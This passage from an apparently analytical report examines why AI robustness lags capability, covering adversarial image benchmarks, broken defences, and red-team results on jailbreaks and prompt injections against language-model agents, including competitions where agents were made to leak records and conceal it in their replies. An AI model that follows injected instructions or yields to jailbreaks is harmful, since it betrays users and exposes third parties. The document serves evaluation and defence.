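On CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes are 54 steps apart, while the attacker can change an image by only 8 steps. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet's classes, leave out a handful of mislabelled duplicates and very noisy images.

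Yang and colleagues then proved that when classes are separated, there is always a classifier that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. It assigns each input to the nearest class. If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, an attacker who moves an image by less than $r$ leaves it closer to its own class than to any other. The classes in the example from Tsipras and colleagues are not separated, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features can take any value.

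This is a good answer to the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict on benchmarks like CIFAR-10, but a weaker one to the claim that robustness is harder to achieve. Building the ideal classifier would require knowing every image that could belong to each class, and a developer has only a sample. Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian problem also has a good robust classifier, but it is hard to find with few examples. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, a network got 83.5% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images right after adversarial training, compared with 93.8% after ordinary training. They blame current training methods, which produce networks that do much better on attacked training images than on attacked test images. They also warn that standard benchmarks are carefully curated, so their classes may be further apart than those a deployed system has to distinguish.

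### How large a robust model must be

A third theoretical argument concerns model size. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) measures robustness by smoothness, specifically the Lipschitz constant $L$, which is the most a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a model outputs $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, an attacker has to move an input by at least $1/L$ to bring the output to zero, so a small $L$ guarantees some robustness.

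They proved that a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples of dimension $d$ must satisfy, roughly,

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A model can usually fit $n$ examples with about $n$ parameters, but it needs about $nd$ to fit them smoothly, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that would mean about 154 million parameters instead of 50,000, if every colour value counted as a separate dimension.

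The argument starts with one fixed smooth function and random labels. In high dimensions, a smooth function is almost constant over most of the data, so the chance that it matches all $n$ labels is at most about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. At least one of these functions is likely to match all the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging this bound gives the law.

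Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in a discussion they call highly speculative. They guessed that digits vary in only 15 to 150 independent ways, which gives a minimum of about one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. The prediction was closer to these results than the old rule of one parameter per example, but some models with fewer parameters than the predicted minimum still did well. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust models of 2021 had between 100 million and one billion.

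The law applies only if the labels are partly random and the model fits them more closely than a perfect predictor of the true pattern could. Without that noise, a much smaller classifier might be both smooth and perfectly accurate. The separation that Yang and colleagues measured makes this a serious possibility for clean image collections. The law also doesn't apply if a developer stops training before the model fits the noise.

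The second assumption, isoperimetry, makes smooth functions almost constant over most of the data. For arbitrary data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) obtains a minimum for $L$ that grows only as $n^{1/d}$. At CIFAR-10's size, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.004, so the bound barely constrains $L$. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) recovers the original law under a weaker assumption about the data, if the number of examples is large enough relative to the model's complexity.

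Bubeck and Sellke also assumed that the parameters are not enormous. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removed that assumption for a common type of two-layer network, though the resulting bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. The assumption can't be removed for all networks, because some three-layer networks with parameters of unlimited size violate the law.

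Even if a robust model must be large, size alone does not make a model robust. Peter cites work on one simple kind of network that stayed fragile at every size. The law also limits how smoothly a model can fit its training data, while benchmarks measure robust accuracy on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two by proving that a sufficiently smooth model that fits the noise in its training labels must have a higher robust error on new data. This result is not enough to predict a RobustBench score from a parameter count.

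### Defences that failed on re-testing

A solved mathematics problem stays solved, but a defence's score can fall when someone finds a better attack, even though the model hasn't changed.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defences that had appeared at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven worked mainly by obscuring the gradient that standard attacks follow. New attacks completely defeated six of these, reducing accuracy to 0% for four and to 5% and 9% for the other two. The seventh, tested on the easier MNIST digits, was partly defeated and kept 55% accuracy.

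The two defences that did not hide the gradient both used adversarial training. One kept its 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and later versions of that method have raised the record to 75%. So adversarial training has outlasted many other methods.

Better testing has not solved the problem. The share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr and colleagues. Yet most of the thirteen defences they re-tested were no more robust than an undefended model. The successful attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than the ones the defences' developers had tried. Twelve of the thirteen development teams agreed that the attack on their defence worked, and the other team did not reply.

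We cannot estimate how often defences fail from the thirteen that all lost accuracy on re-testing, because Tramèr and colleagues picked one defence for each idea they wanted to illustrate. The 2018 figure of seven out of nine is a better guide, because Athalye and colleagues included every ICLR defence that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, except two with mathematical proofs.

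The true robustness of these models never fell. The first tests overestimated it, largely because of how developers tested, which is also central to the measurement explanation. But the errors are mostly overestimates because a score against any attack is an upper bound on robustness, so a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is, but not weaker. On a capability benchmark with a reliable answer key, later testing can't reveal that an answer marked correct was wrong.

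The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a filter that rewrites prompts before the model reads them cannot eliminate every failure if it treats similar prompts similarly and leaves the model as useful as before. Such a filter could still make failures very rare, or give up some usefulness to prevent them.

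### What this predicts about scaling

If the structural explanation is right, larger models and more ordinary training should improve accuracy long before they improve robustness. In the table at the start of this section, the first halving of the error rate has almost no effect on how many attacked images survive, but the fourth raises survival from 29% to 54%. The worst-case argument alone therefore predicts a delay in robustness gains, not a permanent limit on them. Stronger attackers lengthen the delay, because with 100,000 attempts instead of 10,000, the error rate has to be ten times lower for the same share of images to survive.

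Developers should be able to improve robustness directly with more data, larger models and more adversarial training, but this should take more resources than improving ordinary accuracy. The gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images should shrink as the training set grows. Data and model size should also have to grow together, because under Bubeck and Sellke's law, doubling the number of noisy examples doubles the number of parameters needed to fit them equally smoothly.

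The outcome also depends on how much computation attackers use. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on experiments with language models, Gleave (2024) reported that defenders had to use orders of magnitude more computation than attackers. If this disadvantage is structural, it should persist as both sides use more. The explanation would be seriously weakened if ordinary scaling, without adversarial training, raised robust accuracy as readily as average accuracy, even when attackers also used more computation.

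## The case that test design and scoring create the gap

Testers' choices can hold a robustness score down even as models improve. Testers pick the test items, decide whether to forgive occasional mistakes, set the number of attacks and choose the scale for reporting the result. Simple arithmetic shows how much each choice can change the same model's score.

### Tests built from models' mistakes

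Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a tester builds a new benchmark from the 100 it got wrong. The model scores 0% on that benchmark. A later model answers 950 of the original questions correctly, and 40 of its 50 mistakes are among the selected 100, so it scores 60% on the new benchmark. The gain is five percentage points on the full set but 60 on the new one. Selecting questions this way therefore lowers the first score but makes the later rise steeper, as on ImageNet-A. It can hold scores down for years only if testers repeat the selection against each new model.

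*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) collected examples in three rounds. The task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a short passage, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing scores 33%. In each round, paid writers saw a passage and a target answer, and tried to write a sentence that had that answer but fooled the model. The test set for each round contained only sentences that had fooled the model and whose answers other people had confirmed. Before each new round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the examples collected so far, and the writers then tried to fool that model.

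| Model | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (target in round 1) | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa (target in round 2) | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| RoBERTa (target in round 3) | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
| RoBERTa, trained on all three rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

Each new round reset the score. The target in round 2 got 68.7% on the old test but 19.3% on the new one. Its successor raised the round 2 score to 44.3% and then got 20.4% on round 3. (The later targets scored above zero because the writers faced several copies of the model, picked at random for each try.)

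The models became harder to fool between rounds 1 and 3, although someone who saw only each target's score on its own round (0%, 19.3% and 20.4%) might conclude that progress had stopped. The share of sentences people wrote that caused a confirmed model error fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.6% in round 3, or to 6.9% on Wikipedia passages, the only kind used in the earlier rounds.

Selecting test items that fool one model can also reverse its ranking against another. Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same two standard datasets, and RoBERTa scored higher on the standard tests for both. But on rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa scored 25.4% and 22.1%, below BERT's 28.9% and 28.8%, because the writers had picked those items for fooling RoBERTa.

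Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned this method into a public platform with four language tasks. They accept that scores from different rounds aren't comparable, and liken the rounds to annual translation contests, which use a new test set each year. They recommend testing every model on all the rounds and on good fixed tests. In their hate-speech task, the target models scored lower on data from later rounds, although writers were fooling them less often. The final model scored 94% on a separate set of diagnostic tests.

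The same thing happens when testers select attacks instead of questions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the public competition that CAISI helped to analyse. In that competition, 0.5% of all attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers then collected 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and ran them on every model. The success rate rose to 2.5% for Opus 4.5 and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

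Only 44 of the collected attacks came from successes against Opus 4.5, and at least half of those worked on it again. None of the attacks collected from successes against Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker target, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester could therefore report a success rate of 0%, 2.5% or more than 50% for the same model, depending on where the attacks came from. Anthropic warned in July 2026 that the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wasn't comparable with the rest, because contestants had practised on that model when they created the attacks.

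### Credit only for a perfect set of answers

To measure consistency, a tester might reword each question in 24 ways and give credit only if the model gets all 24 right. If the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it earns credit with probability $p^{24}$.

| Right on each variant | Right on all 24 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 99% | 79% |
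| 99.9% | 98% |

If its mistakes were independent, a model that is right 95% of the time would score well on an ordinary benchmark but poorly on one that requires correct answers to all 24 variants of a question. In practice the mistakes are not independent, since a model that doesn't know the answer will probably fail on most of the wordings. If a model got every variant right for 95% of questions and every variant wrong for the rest, it would score 95% under both scoring methods. Real scores should lie between these extremes, and the gap between the average score and the all-24 score is larger when the mistakes are scattered across more questions.

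This kind of scoring explains low scores better than it explains slow progress. When the average rises from 80% to 90%, the all-24 score gains fewer than eight points, but when the average rises from 95% to 99%, the all-24 score gains about 50. If strict scoring were the whole reason for the lag, scores on strict benchmarks would stay near zero and then rise sharply soon after ordinary scores passed 95%.

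### How many attempts the attacker gets

In November 2025, The Decoder reported that Gray Swan's prompt injections worked on Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with a single attempt. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. These were unusually strong attacks. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan chose them from a competition with thousands of expert participants because they had worked on several models.

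If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the success rate within $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^k$$

which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rate is a little lower at ten attempts and much lower at a hundred. This suggests that some of the test scenarios were far harder to attack than others. Suppose, for example, that each attempt had a 7.5% chance in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the remaining 37%. The rates would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as measured. Other mixtures would fit too, but if attempts within a scenario were independent, an attempt must have had less than a 2% chance in at least a quarter of the scenarios.

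The three figures measure somewhat different things. The one-attempt rate depends both on how many scenarios are vulnerable and on how easily an attack succeeds in each. By a hundred attempts, an attack has succeeded in nearly every vulnerable scenario, so the rate mostly reflects how many scenarios are vulnerable.

Anthropic's July 2026 tests show the same concentration. When Claude Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. In the coding tests, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. A developer could truthfully report either that the model resisted more than 99% of the coding attacks or that it failed in about a third of the coding scenarios.

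A defence can even improve one count while worsening the other. Anthropic added a safeguard that inspects the material an agent reads before the agent acts on it. With the safeguard, the share of coding attacks that succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from eight to eleven. Chance could easily explain differences this small, but a table with only one of the two counts would make the safeguard look clearly helpful or clearly harmful.

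Developers don't agree on which number to publish. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for several 2026 models and found that Anthropic gave results for up to 200 attempts against Opus 4.8, OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic has also changed its own headline figure, replacing a benchmark that went up to 100 attempts with one that stops at 15. Opus 4.5's 63% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not comparable, since both the attacks and the number of attempts are different.

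### Percentage points and log-odds

A rise from 50% to 90% is 40 percentage points, and a rise from 90% to 99% is only nine. Yet the second removes nine tenths of the remaining mistakes, and the first removes only four fifths. Log-odds are a common way to put such changes on a fairer footing:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The log-odds are 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, so the step from 50% to 90% is about as large as the step from 90% to 99%. This scale also suits the capability index of Ho and colleagues, whose formula implies that a benchmark's log-odds rise linearly with model capability.

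| Benchmark | Change in score | Points per year | Log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% to 74.2% in 22 months | 36 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 2% to 90.2% in 34 months | 31 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 65.9% to 75.28% in 5½ years | 1.7 | 0.08 |

Progress on CIFAR-10 is still comparatively slow when measured in log-odds instead of percentage points. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose 21 times as fast as those on CIFAR-10 in percentage points and 23 times as fast in log-odds. With the fairer starting score of 26.6%, they still rose about 14 times as fast in log-odds.

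No change of scale could reverse the comparison with ImageNet-A. Scores there rose through the whole range from 65.9% to 75.28%, and much more, in about half the time, so the rise on ImageNet-A is larger on any scale that puts higher scores above lower ones. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam covered all but the last percentage point of the same range in 22 months.

Other comparisons change when gains are measured in log-odds instead of percentage points. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of scenarios that withstood 15 prompt injections rose from 94.5% to 98.0%. This 3.5-point gain from a single release is less than half the total gain on CIFAR-10 since 2020, but in log-odds it is 1.05, more than twice the CIFAR-10 gain. OpenAI's gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is small on either scale, at 0.8 points or 0.05 in log-odds.

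The choice of scale doesn't change which of two models does better on a test, but it can greatly change the size of the lead. In Anthropic's 2025 coding tests, a single attack succeeded 17.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3% against Opus 4.5. With 200 attempts the rates were 70% and 10%, so Opus's lead grew from 17 to 60 percentage points, while the ratio between the rates shrank from 59 to 7. In log-odds the lead was roughly stable, at 4.3 with one attempt and 3.0 with 200.

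If the variants are independent, the log-odds of passing all 24 always rise at least as fast as the log-odds of passing a single one, so strict scoring doesn't slow progress on that scale either. For example, when the single-variant score rises from 95% to 99%, a gain of 1.7 in log-odds, the all-24 score rises from 29% to 79%, a gain of 2.2.

A given gain may be harder to achieve on one benchmark than on another, and no choice of scale can fix that. In Ho and colleagues' formula, each benchmark has its own slope, and log-odds rise slowly with capability where the slope is shallow. A shallow slope for robust accuracy would mean that general capability does little to improve it, which would be a finding about models rather than a fault in the scale.

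### Loose objectives and weak attacks

Poor tests can also slow real progress by sending researchers in the wrong direction. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) attributes the lack of progress over the previous decade largely to a narrow pursuit of benchmark numbers without rigorous testing. Researchers proposed one improvised defence after another, and better attacks later bypassed more than 50 of them. On this view, the low scores are accurate, and poor testing is partly why they are low.

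Schwinn and colleagues expect language models to be harder to test than image classifiers. People disagree about which answers are harmful. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it, so the score mixes robustness with a design choice. Testers often use another language model to judge the answers, but Schwinn and colleagues cite evidence that such judges are often only slightly better than guessing. Developers also update commercial models without notice. When an updated model resists a published attack, outsiders can't tell whether the model is more robust or the developer has only blocked that attack.

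They propose breaking the problem into smaller tests with outcomes that anyone can check, such as whether an attacker can make a model reveal a hidden key, and running them on openly available models. They accept that narrow tests may miss the failures that matter in practice. People working directly on real systems have found simple weaknesses that automated attacks missed.

This account of wasted effort is plausible, but it supports the measurement explanation less than it seems to. Automated attacks on language models often fail even when the model has no special defence, and skilled human attackers still do better. If testers replaced these weak attacks with strong ones, robustness scores would fall and the gap with capability scores would widen.

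Loose objectives also cannot explain the slow progress on CIFAR-10. Schwinn and colleagues themselves describe earlier research on image robustness as having clear objectives, standard datasets and generally reliable attacks. Researchers have had all three since RobustBench appeared in 2020, but the best score has risen by less than ten points since then.

### Attack sets that go stale

Testers who keep the same attacks for too long make progress look faster than it is. On one benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 63% of the time within a hundred attempts. Anthropic had retired that benchmark by July 2026, after it went in under a year from being a hard test to one that barely distinguished new models.

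Anthropic had a similar experience with computer use. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 withstood every attack in its test when it reasoned at length before acting, even with 200 attempts per scenario and no extra safeguards. Anthropic called the test saturated and promised stronger attacks. In the July 2026 tests, attacks succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in seven of 14 scenarios under the same conditions. Stronger attacks are the most likely reason, although the scores alone can't rule out that Opus 4.8 was less robust.

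In CAISI's experiment, attacks made for one model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%, which suggests how large this bias can be. Dziemian and colleagues think security benchmarks go out of date even faster than capability benchmarks, because attacks and defences both keep changing. They plan to hold a new competition every quarter.

They also gave developers the successful attacks on their own models to study. This should make the models safer. But if a developer trains a model on those attacks, the model's score on a benchmark that reuses them will overstate how well it would resist new ones.

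Even attacks from a program that learns can become outdated. For the July coding tests, Gray Swan's Shade program developed attacks against an earlier set of models, and the testers then used those attacks on the latest ones. The attack success rate fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. If Shade's earlier set included Opus 4.8, part of that improvement came from using old attacks on a new model.

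A trend is easiest to read when old and new models are both tested on old and new items, as in the grid for *Adversarial NLI*, because new attacks can hide progress and old ones can exaggerate it. Such grids are expensive. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of a checked example in *Adversarial NLI* at about a dollar, roughly twice that of an example in an ordinary dataset for the same task, and expected the price to rise as models became harder to fool.

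### Gaps that test design cannot explain

Selecting images that a model gets wrong can't explain a gap between its two scores on the same images with the same labels. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model scored about 20 points lower on attacked copies of the CIFAR-10 test images than on the originals, and nobody had selected those images for that model's failures. The gap was almost 94 points for the ordinary classifier that Yang and colleagues trained. A critic could still argue that some attacked images no longer fit their labels, which would limit how high a model could score.

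Strict scoring does account for these gaps, in that they would nearly vanish if testers averaged over random changes to each image instead of taking the worst one. Whether the gaps are artefacts depends on who chooses the input. If an opponent can pick the change, an average over random changes doesn't measure how the system will perform. Kiela and colleagues deliberately collected adversarial examples because they consider the average case much less interesting than the worst case for critical systems that deal with people.

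Often nobody is rewording questions to make the model fail. Each customer asks in one wording, so a model that is right on 95% of wordings will help 95% of customers if all the wordings are equally common. The 29% score is the share of questions on which no customer gets a wrong answer, which matters to an organisation that has promised everyone the same answer.

The right number of attempts also depends on the attacker's situation. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make real attackers easier to catch, which is a reason to give more weight to the one-attempt rate. However, an attacker can reach every agent that reads a public web page by hiding a single instruction there, and Dziemian and colleagues add that agents may handle thousands of outside inputs a day. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol.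 At those rates, a thousand attacks of the same quality would succeed about twice against Opus 5 and 31 times against GPT-5.6 Sol.

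## The case that robustness depends on targeted work

If the effort explanation is right, a developer's work on one kind of robustness should improve that kind quickly, while kinds that nobody worked on should change little. The opposing view is that general progress will improve robustness without targeted work. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on two years of testing at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Davies (2025) recalled that people once expected slightly smarter models to understand when someone was trying to misuse them and to stop giving harmful answers.

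### Safeguards against misuse

UK AISI tests models for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to make the first model answer requests about biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The second model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. Over roughly the same period, the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months, which is a factor of 1.7 in six months.

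Hours of expert time and length of task are different quantities, and two models are too few to establish a trend. Davies calls the time taken a "pretty rough metric". The testers also found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Still, a fortyfold rise in expert time over half a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that every kind of robustness must improve slowly.

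The second model was probably more capable as well as better defended, so the timings alone don't show how much of the difference came from defensive effort. Comparisons within a single model avoid this problem because general capability stays the same. According to Davies, one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes this thirtyfold difference to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers that detect one kind of misuse. UK AISI notes that topics with few harmless uses may also be easier to defend without getting in ordinary users' way, which could explain part of the difference.

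Robustness also varies widely between developers. Among the latest models that Davies compared, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, found an even larger spread in July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 expert-guided ones. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

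| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert-guided ones | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

All four were their developers' flagship models, so a difference in general capability is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Expert-guided jailbreaks included ten universal ones for biological requests against Grok 4.3 but none against Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer version was no better or was worse. A general gain in intelligence should have helped in all five areas, so a gain in only one looks much more like the result of specific work on biology.

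FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), attributes the two strongest models' results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. It adds that other developers could copy those defences, because every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack. However, FAR.AI measured how hard each model was to break, not how much each company had spent, so the link to effort is partly an inference.

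Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and the strongest models do less well against these. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI then found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. The testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, which real attackers can't, so these times aren't comparable with the seven hours in the earlier test. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak, but UK AISI expects more testing to turn up similar ones.

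This repair work succeeded against the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's own automated tests found. With that jailbreak, the model could complete 83.0% of the tasks on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when the blocking was off and 10.0% when the safeguards were on. After OpenAI added further defences, the figure fell to 0%. A developer can evidently block a known jailbreak within weeks, although testers with enough access can still find new ones within hours.

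Training also appears to have made the next model more robust. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited new robustness training techniques. But Astra is also more capable, and comparing the two finished models can't show how much of the gain came from the new training.

### Science scores and resistance to attack

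UK AISI tested whether more capable models are also more robust by comparing models' resistance to attacks with their scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly more robust, but a linear fit on GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$).

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their own rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. The attackers beat all 22 models in all 44 scenarios. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. Most of these models failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts.

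In some pairs of models, differences in robustness don't match differences in capability. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and did better on capability benchmarks, but it wasn't correspondingly harder to attack.

The selection of attacks may have made the link between capability and robustness look stronger than it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models, was not in the competition, so the organisers had not chosen any of the 4,700 attacks for their success against it, while the older models faced attacks that had already worked on them.

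Dziemian and colleagues analysed a later competition, which gave almost the same result. The correlation between GPQA scores and attack success was −0.31 ($R^2$ = 0.096). The competition had 464 participants, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. An attack normally counted only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened.

That correlation of −0.31 was not statistically significant (p = 0.3), and with only 13 models it would have had to be much stronger to be significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29. At −0.74, capability would account for about half of the variation in robustness, while at 0.29, more capable models would be slightly easier to attack. The two competitions agree closely, but they are therefore only weak evidence that capability has no effect.

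These results are better evidence that things other than capability matter a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. Uneven attention from attackers probably doesn't explain such differences. The organisers hid the models' names, most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers didn't have clearly higher failure rates.

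Dziemian and colleagues credit the differences mainly to model family and training methods. Within one family, capability did seem to help. From the smallest model to the largest, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Perhaps a larger model makes better use of the same safety training. But the pattern doesn't always hold. In Anthropic's browser tests in July 2026, the cheaper Sonnet 5 did far better than Mythos 5.

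OpenAI's tests on known prompt injections show a similar mixture.

| Model | Attacks through connected apps resisted | Attacks through search and function calls resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.9% | 89.7% |

Targeted training would explain two results more easily than general capability would. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the score on the first test rose by 32 points, but the score on the second rose by only 14. Terra, a cheaper and less capable model than Sol, also did better than Sol on the second test. Scores did rise with every generation, however, as they would if capability were responsible.

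However, targeted training doesn't always produce a robust model. Meta trained SecAlign-70B specifically to resist prompt injection, but Dziemian and colleagues place it among the open-weight models, which were generally less robust than the closed ones.

### Tests on which capability helps

Some kinds of robustness do rise with general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for them systematically in *Safetywashing*. Their title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress, and they wanted a way to tell the two apart.

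They began with the scores of $n$ models on $m$ capability benchmarks, which form a table $A$ with one row per model. After rescaling each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, they calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. These correlations form a matrix $C$, and the next step is to find the weights $v$ that satisfy

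$$C v = \lambda v$$

for the largest possible $\lambda$. Each model's capability score is its entry in $Av$, a weighted sum in which a benchmark counts for more if it agrees with the others. The share of variation in the rankings that this one score captures is $\lambda/m$.

Ren and colleagues used 14 benchmarks, including GPQA and tests of mathematics and common sense. The score captured 71% of the variation in results across 22 chat models. If every pair of benchmarks were equally correlated, that would mean a correlation of about 0.69 between any two. The score also had a correlation of 0.96 with the logarithm of the computation used in training.

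They could then calculate any safety test's rank correlation with the capability score. Positive numbers below mean that more capable models did better. Base models are models that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

| Test | Models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDemonstration | chat | 0.75 |
| AdvGLUE | chat | 0.68 |
| AdvGLUE++ | chat | 0.58 |
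| CyberSecEval 2, prompt injection | base | −0.13 |
| HarmBench, plain harmful requests | chat | 0.08 |
| HarmBench, plain harmful requests | base | −0.51 |

The first three tests use ordinary language tasks with misleading changes or examples. HarmBench measures whether models can be made to help with harmful requests, and more capable models did worse on it under attack. Ren and colleagues observe that fixed tests tended to correlate more highly with capability than tests that generate new attacks. That fits the measurement explanation, since fixed attacks go out of date as models improve.

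The split may also arise because the benchmarks define robustness differently. On AdvGLUE, a robust model still gets the right answer, so being good at the task helps directly. On HarmBench, a robust model declines to answer, and a more capable model may be better at providing what the attacker wants. The last row of the table supports this reading, since the more capable base models did worse even on plain requests with no attack. This relationship disappeared among chat models, presumably because developers had trained them to refuse.

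If that is right, capability should improve robustness wherever resisting interference is part of doing the task well. Shopping for a user is a good example. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, September 2026) tested agents on nine simulated shopping sites, each in two versions with the same products and prices. One version was neutral, and the other used eight common sales practices, such as sponsored listings, urgent messages and fees that appear late, to steer buyers away from the best product. Each task had one product that best met the user's stated needs.

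Across five model families, agents bought the correct product 78.6% of the time on the neutral sites and 17.3% of the time on the manipulative ones. But more capable models did better. On 20 tasks from the manipulative version of the general retail site, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 all scored about zero with brief reasoning, while GPT-5.5 scored 11.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.7%. The smaller models in Sol's generation did worse, with Luna scoring 0% and Terra 11.7%. When Sol reasoned at length, its score rose to 90.0%.

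The gain from longer reasoning is the best evidence in this section against the effort explanation. The differences between model generations could reflect targeted training as well as capability, but the same Sol model rose from 51.7% to 90.0% with longer reasoning and no new robustness training. However, GPT-5.5 rose from 11.7% to 50.0% with medium reasoning and did not improve with more.

CAVEAT also differs from a test with a real attacker. The sites used fixed sales tactics to promote a randomly chosen set of products, and nobody redesigned the sites to fool Sol after watching how it shopped. The result is therefore better evidence of how Sol handles misleading conditions than of its adversarial robustness.

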